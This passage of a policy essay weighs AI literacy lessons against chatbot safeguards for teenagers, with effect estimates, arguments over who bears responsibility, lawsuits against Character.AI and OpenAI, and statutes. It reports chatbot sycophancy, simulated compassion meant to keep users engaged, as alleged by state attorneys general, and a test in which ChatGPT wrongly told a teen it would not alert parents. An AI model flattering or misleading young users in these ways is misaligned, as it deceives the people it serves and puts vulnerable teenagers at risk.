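No one seems to have measured this effect for chatbots. Common Sense Media warns that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence, but it tested the product, not the parents. The little evidence from parents is more reassuring. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), parents said that strong guardrails would not be enough and that they would still want to protect their children and teach them when not to trust AI. But those were opinions about young children's play, and parents may behave differently once a teenager's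 account shows that the protections are on.

A safeguard could lull young people into having more risky conversations. The safeguard in the main example leaves 58% of the harm, so risky conversations would have to rise by 72% to cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.72). With a safeguard that handles only 20% of conversations well, a 14% rise would be enough. Lulling is therefore a serious worry mainly when a weak safeguard looks like a strong one.

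Lessons could have a similar side effect if trained pupils trusted or used chatbots more. A lesson that prevents 10% of the harm loses all its benefit if risky conversations rise by about 11%. Driver education, which led teenagers to get licenses sooner, shows how this can happen.

Measured trust in AI does not seem to rise after training. It fell in both of Fan and colleagues' groups of adults, perhaps because both the tutorial and the history video covered AI's limitations. Clerc and colleagues found no clear change in their French pupils' reported trust after the workshop. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite research in which knowing more about AI tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings users can't see, while finding AI more useful tends to increase reliance. A course that mostly shows pupils how to get good results might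 therefore increase their reliance even if it also explains the faults. None of these researchers recorded whether people used chatbots more after training, which the calculation requires.

A product can also weaken the user's own judgment by doing the judging for her. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people judged news much more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but that their accuracy without help declined over four weeks. That chatbot helped users rather than restricting them, so the result is weak evidence about refusals or crisis messages. It is more relevant to products that check facts for pupils.

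The two can also work together. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning cut adults' attitude change by 48%. If a company showed it wherever its teen mode applied, the share prevented would be 0.6 × 0.48 ≈ 0.29, three times what the classroom lesson achieves in the example. The benefit would probably shrink as teenagers got used to the warning.

### The five risks, one at a time

| Risk | What lessons can do | What safeguards can do | What neither reaches |
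|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Teach pupils to question replies and check them elsewhere (56% fewer weak prompts left uncorrected in France) | Give hints instead of solutions, which avoided a 17% drop in exam scores in Turkey | A plausible error on something the pupil can't easily look up |
| Persuasion and flattery | Make people harder to persuade (odds 42% lower in an adult trial) | Show warnings or flags (belief change 78% smaller among adults) | Agreement with her own account of a quarrel, which she has no reason to doubt |
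| Emotional dependence | Unknown, since no completed trial appears to exist | Make the chatbot less warm, which British adults found just as helpful | Loneliness, and apps designed to keep users talking |
| Harmful content and crises | Teach pupils whom to tell, though nobody has tested whether they then do | Refuse dangerous requests and refer users to help (74% of warranted cases) | A vague message from an account the company takes for an adult's |
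| Private information | Teach a short rule about what never to type | Limit storage, training and advertising | Details a teenager has to give to get useful help |

The case for lessons over safeguards is strongest for wrong answers. In the Common Sense Media survey of schoolwork, 70% of teenagers used AI for school, and nearly two-thirds of those used it to do their thinking for them. Teen mode did little to prevent this, since ChatGPT completed all 80 test assignments when Study mode was off. With d that close to zero, even the modest lesson in the example prevents more harm than the safeguard. The Turkish hint-only tutor shows that a better safeguard is possible, at least in a supervised classroom.

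The order is reversed for sexual roleplay. ChatGPT refused every such request in the tests, so d was about 1 and S is about equal to the share of conversations in which the rules apply. A lesson would have to persuade a curious teenager never to ask. The company can gain more by recognizing more minors than by improving its refusals, which already work.

Crises are harder to place, because d depends on what counts as good handling. For a message like Maya's, d is high if encouragement to tell an adult is enough and very low if the reply must include a hotline. Lessons could help by explaining how the safeguards work. In one test on a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it would not contact parents, although a parent was linked and alerts were on. A pupil who knows how alerts work would not rely on that promise, or on an alert being sent. The lesson should also give her the name of someone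 to call.

The row for emotional dependence has the fewest entries. Qiu and colleagues found that Chinese middle school pupils mainly used chatbots as tools and showed little of the strong emotional trust that news stories describe, so a course for every pupil may mostly reach those who don't need it. A safeguard limited to companion apps would miss children who turn to general chatbots for friendship and emotional support. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, set out to learn how common this is in *Talking to machines* (2026). Making general chatbots less warm with minors would reach those children, but nobody has tested over months how this affects teenagers who have no one else to turn to.

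Privacy depends most on what Maya types, and ChatGPT's default settings do little to protect her. When Common Sense Media created its teen accounts, personalized advertising and memory, which lets ChatGPT use earlier chats, were on by default, although no ads appeared on the free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Asking for data to be deleted stops its future use in training but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A rule against typing her full name, address or school is short enough to remember, so r and t may be higher than for any other lesson here, though no trial has measured either. The rule can't protect what she writes about feeling low, because she has to say what is wrong to get a useful reply. Once she sends that message, only the company can limit what happens to it.

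## Who should carry the duty: arguments and law

The worked example compared how much harm lessons and safeguards could prevent, but left open who should have to act and who should be held responsible when nobody does. People give four main answers: teach young people first, build safety in first, keep minors off chatbots until the products are safe, or share the duty. These positions overlap, and OpenAI alone has made statements that fit three of them.

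### Teaching first

OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026) records a historical case for teaching that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made at a company event in June. After about 1490, he said, Europe taught people to read while China's rulers saw the spread of knowledge as a threat, and the two regions diverged for 500 years. He concluded, "You can't do literacy by banning books." The history is shaky, since Chinese printers were producing books centuries before Gutenberg, but the case for teaching doesn't depend on it. Teen modes end at 18, and many teenagers already use chatbots that have none. A pupil who has learned to check answers can do it with any product, including ones that don't exist yet.

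Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, gave the best reply on the same panel. She supports teaching, and France aims to train 15 million people in AI by 2030. But she said that no literacy effort can work if companies don't know how old their users are. Nobody would teach a six-year-old to drive, she said, even with a seat belt. French children open their first social media account at eight on average, although the platforms' minimum age is 13.

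Lehane's comparison also leaves out what makes chatbots hard to judge. Unlike a book, a chatbot can detect that its reader is upset and change its argument. But neither he nor anyone else on the panel offered lessons as a replacement for safeguards.

### Building safety in first

In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), asked Congress to require independent testing for psychological and social harm before children can use an AI system. He also asked for the most protective settings to be the default, and for limits on features that exist to keep people talking. He argued in part that young people can't reasonably understand how companies record and analyze what they type, so their consent means little.

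A psychologist who served on an APA expert panel argues in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* that parents can't carry the burden alone because "It's not a fair fight." A company can change its product overnight and sees millions of conversations, while Maya's mother sees none of them. AI lessons also reach richer schools first, judging by RAND's survey of teacher training. A default setting works the same way in every district, provided the company recognizes the pupil as a minor.

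OpenAI wrote in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (June 2026) that responsibility "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves", and it backed annual risk assessments and independent audits. Meetali Jain, who directs the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). Her worry has some basis, because the June document also calls for a ban on privacy-invasive targeted advertising to young people, yet Common Sense Media later found personalized advertising switched on by default in OpenAI's teen accounts.

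The main objection is to how lawmakers would enforce safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy methods that failed with social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose warns that these methods could cut children off from useful tools without protecting them, and that a patchwork of state laws would make compliance harder. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, but the objection to broad limits is reasonable. It applies much less to narrow changes in chatbot behavior, such as giving hints instead of answers or being less warm. Ambrose's own proposals also rely on parental controls, which Torney and Radesky say don't help most families.

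Prinstein's testing rule has a practical problem too. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist at the nonprofit everyone.AI, said on the June panel that today's model may be very different from the one available in three months. A single test before launch would soon be out of date, so companies would have to repeat it whenever they changed the model.

### Keeping minors off until the products are safe

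After testing ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media's institute asked OpenAI on October 7, 2026, to stop marketing the product and keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe experience (Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). The argument for waiting is that teenagers bear the risk when a company releases a product first and repairs it later. Having to wait also gives the company a strong reason to finish the repairs.

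OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published before Common Sense Media asked for a pause until the product is safe, compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. It adds that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Neither point fully answers that request, because the pause could be much shorter than a childhood and "productivity" may include having ChatGPT write the essay. A better argument against the pause is that closing ChatGPT to minors could push some of them toward less careful products.

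A pause also needs a test that the product can pass to have it lifted. The institute has its own thresholds, but it is a campaigning group and should not be the only judge. Its head, Tom Siegel, does not think a ban would remove the need for teaching. He told Fried that parents still need to have serious conversations with teenagers about AI and find them other support for homework and personal problems.

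In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts also restricted access. New York City announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Schools have good reasons to keep chatbots out of lessons, such as making sure pupils do their own work, but a school ban has no effect on Maya's conversation at home at eleven at night. Districts that ban the tools could still teach about them, for example by having pupils judge printed answers.

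### Sharing the duty

Most organizations prefer to spread the duty across several groups. In a November advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, the American Psychological Association (2025) called for action from consumers, caregivers, educators, policymakers and developers. In testimony, Prinstein had likewise asked Congress to fund AI literacy in schools alongside the safety rules. The idea also came up on October 5, 2026, at a forum OpenAI held in Washington on responsible AI for teenagers. Langreo (2026) reported in Education Week that panelists discussed how to give companies incentives to build responsible products.

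The panel shows one weakness of this position. Lehane moderated, and the speakers came from the APA, CodeAI, everyone.AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. OpenAI describes the first three as partners or collaborators. Its work with the APA, announced in August, includes guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) gives no funding terms. Partnerships like these can help the people who build the product learn from psychologists, but they also make it awkward for the partners to say that one party should bear most of the responsibility.

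When a duty is shared, each party can wait for the others to act, so there needs to be a rule for dividing it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the burden should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. OpenAI can refuse sexual roleplay for every recognized minor at once, and no lesson could match that. Maya can easily leave her address out of a message, whereas a filter would have to guess which addresses matter. But the cheapest measure must also work, and a single cheap lesson prevents very little harm if pupils forget it by spring.

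### Does stressing skills suit the industry?

Critics suspect that companies favor AI literacy because it doesn't require them to change their products. The behavioral scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make a broader version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. An "i-frame" measure helps individuals cope with the system they live in, for example by reminding them to save energy. An "s-frame" measure changes the system, for example by taxing carbon. They argue that businesses have promoted i-frame measures to head off s-frame ones, as when the oil company BP helped popularize the personal carbon footprint. They also criticize their own earlier research on small nudges for taking attention away from larger reforms.

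Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments on climate policy. People who learned about a mild measure, enrolling customers in green energy by default, became less willing to support a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that a school can teach AI literacy without weakening support for chatbot safeguards if it tells parents how small and short-lived the effects of most lessons are. A district that announces it has "prepared students for AI" could weaken that support.

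In *Media literacy – everyone's favourite solution to the problems of regulation* (2018), Sonia Livingstone, a researcher on children and the internet, observes that politicians turn to education when regulation looks difficult, although good education is itself slow and expensive. She also argues that people can't become literate in something illegible. A pupil who has learned to recognize flattery still can't find out from the chat window what a company rewarded its model for during training. Livingstone doesn't oppose teaching. She helped draft the United Nations' 2021 guidance on children's rights in the digital environment (General Comment No. 25), which asks governments to put digital literacy in the curriculum and to make businesses respect children's rights.

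Commentators on Chater and Loewenstein's article replied that the two kinds of measure often support each other. With chatbots, for example, parental alerts protect only families who know how to link their accounts, and a person who understands a manipulative design may want it banned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found something similar in a British experiment. Adults who saw the chatbot's hidden instructions resisted its arguments better and also supported somewhat stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The plain AI label had no such effect. So the content of a lesson matters. A course on writing good prompts would give pupils little reason to question a product, but a course on how companies train and profit from chatbots might give them more.

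OpenAI's record is mixed. It has publicly supported mandatory safeguards, and in January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in backing a youth safety measure in California. But in court, as the suits below show, it has pointed to the user's conduct.

### Company-funded lessons

AI companies now pay for a lot of AI education. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a $23 million training academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years, at about $58 per teacher. Besides its partnership with CodeAI, OpenAI publishes guides for families in more than 50 languages. The OpenAI Foundation supports the institute that gave ChatGPT its worst rating, so funding doesn't always lead to a favorable review.

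No published study appears to have measured whether pupils use chatbots more safely after any of these programs. The tobacco industry's history suggests caution in judging them by their funders. In the late 1990s, Philip Morris ran television advertisements telling teenagers not to smoke. In *Getting to the Truth* (2002), Farrelly, Healton and colleagues surveyed American 12- to 17-year-olds and found that those who had seen the advertisements were more open to smoking. Those who had seen a rival campaign attacking the industry's conduct held stronger anti-tobacco views. These are correlations, and teenagers drawn to smoking may have noticed the company's advertisements more.

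A company can also pay for a good course for self-interested reasons. *Avoiding "Truth"* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006) used internal documents to trace how two tobacco companies promoted Life Skills Training in schools, the drug education program with some of the best long-term results. The important questions are whether the funder can shape the content and whether outsiders measure the results. For courses about chatbots, a revealing check is whether pupils learn when to close the app, since a company has least reason to pay for that lesson.

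### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

American product law has dealt with a similar question for decades, because manufacturers often argue that they told the user to be careful. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, is the standard summary of that law. It isn't binding, but many courts follow it. Under Section 2, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

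Under comment l to that section, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and can't substitute a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment gives the example of a garbage truck with a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker loses his balance on the step and the machine severs his foot. The warning was clear, but it could not stop him from slipping, and a guard might have prevented the injury. He can still try to prove that the design was defective.

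The Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1998 in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. Despite a prominent warning label, a mechanic put a tire on a rim of the wrong size and leaned over it while inflating it, and the tire exploded. The company lost anyway, because competitors were already using a safer design.

The drafters also explained that warnings can fail because they don't reach users, or because users are inattentive or lack the motivation to follow them. Classroom lessons fail for the same reasons. They are also a weaker defense because a school gives them, not the chatbot's maker, so OpenAI could hardly excuse an unsafe feature by pointing to the AI course in Charleston.

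Under the rule, an adequate warning is also normally enough when no reasonable design can remove a risk. Nobody can yet build a chatbot that never makes a mistake about chemistry, so the law may require only a notice telling Maya to check important answers. It is much harder to argue that nobody could build a chatbot that refuses to act as a 14-year-old's boyfriend.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

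To use this rule, families must first persuade a court that a chatbot is a product rather than a service or a form of speech. The leading case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury in her case decided whether the design was defective.

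The distinction matters because the First Amendment limits the government's control of speech. At a Washington panel in September, recorded by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said neither extreme was right, since some of what developers do is expressive and some is not. She thought the greatest danger was officials trying to control which viewpoints people encounter. A rule about parental alerts or age checks raises this problem much less than a rule about what a chatbot may say on a subject.

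Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. They asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, which are in effect alternative designs. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbade bypassing its protections.

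This defense puts the duty on the user. A plaintiff's own conduct can reduce or defeat a claim, but courts usually judge a child's care against that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A jury could also decide that a careful designer should expect a distressed teenager to break the rules.

Many of the alternative designs now exist. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI withdrew open-ended chats for minors that November. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove an earlier defect, though they may admit it to show that the change was feasible. Plaintiffs must also show that an alternative would have been reasonable, and courts consider its drawbacks for other users. Those would include the false alarms and misclassified adults that come with age estimation.

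On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, plus penalties and damages. Some of their demands, such as limits on self-improving AI, go well beyond children's safety. OpenAI answered that it already had age-specific protections and would work with states on industry-wide rules.

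These suits rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead the public, and center on the claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was. That is easier to prove in one respect, because a state need not show that ChatGPT caused a particular child's death. But a company can answer a charge of deception by promising less, and a franker disclaimer would not make Maya any safer. The requested product changes matter more to her than the penalties.

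*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a similar approach won $942 million from Meta, that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against the company, and that seven of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private suits are under way.

### What statutes require

Unlike lawsuits, which come after the harm, statutes can set duties beforehand. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) counted around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures this year, of which 16 became law. The table sorts the main rules by what they act on.

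| Rule | Acts on | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Product | A crisis protocol, and reminders for known minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Product | Tell users that they are talking to an AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Product | No harmful exploitation of a person's age |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | User, but only staff | AI literacy among the people who run a company's AI |
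| UK Online Safety Act | Product and access | Keep children from harmful content, with age checks |
| UK Children's Code | Product | High privacy settings by default for children |
| Ofcom's media literacy duty (UK) | User | The regulator must promote media literacy |
| New York City and Los Angeles school rules | Access | No generative AI for the pupils covered |

California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Companies must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation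 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

Maya might get very little from this law. Her conversation is too short for the three-hour reminder, and feeling low for weeks isn't a statement about suicide or self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed this one. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could show that certain harms were not foreseeable, and Newsom feared it would amount to a ban.

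The EU's disclosure duty has applied since August 2, 2026, except where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A plain label did not reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Article 5 goes further by forbidding AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. Regulators would have to prove both the exploitation and the harm, so it is a rule for extreme cases.

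The Act's AI literacy duty covers only a company's own staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing it by having governments encourage literacy training instead. The amendments that came into force in July 2026 did not extend the duty to customers, so it does not require companies to teach teenage users about AI. They postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software that grades pupils, until December 2027. They also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, which applies from December 2, 2026.

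A new EU product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and counts medically recognized psychological harm as damage. Its preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, a position similar to the one in comment l.

In Britain, whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another. A chatbot that only talked privately with its user could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. But those duties would not cover a chatbot telling a girl she doesn't need to talk to it less, because that isn't illegal.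 The Department for Education's safety standards for AI products do cover manipulation and emotional dependence, but they are guidance and apply to tools used in schools.

Britain's rules on teaching work more slowly. Ofcom must promote media literacy but can choose how, and the government plans to add more of it to England's national curriculum from September 2028. A pupil who is 14 now will be about 16 by then.
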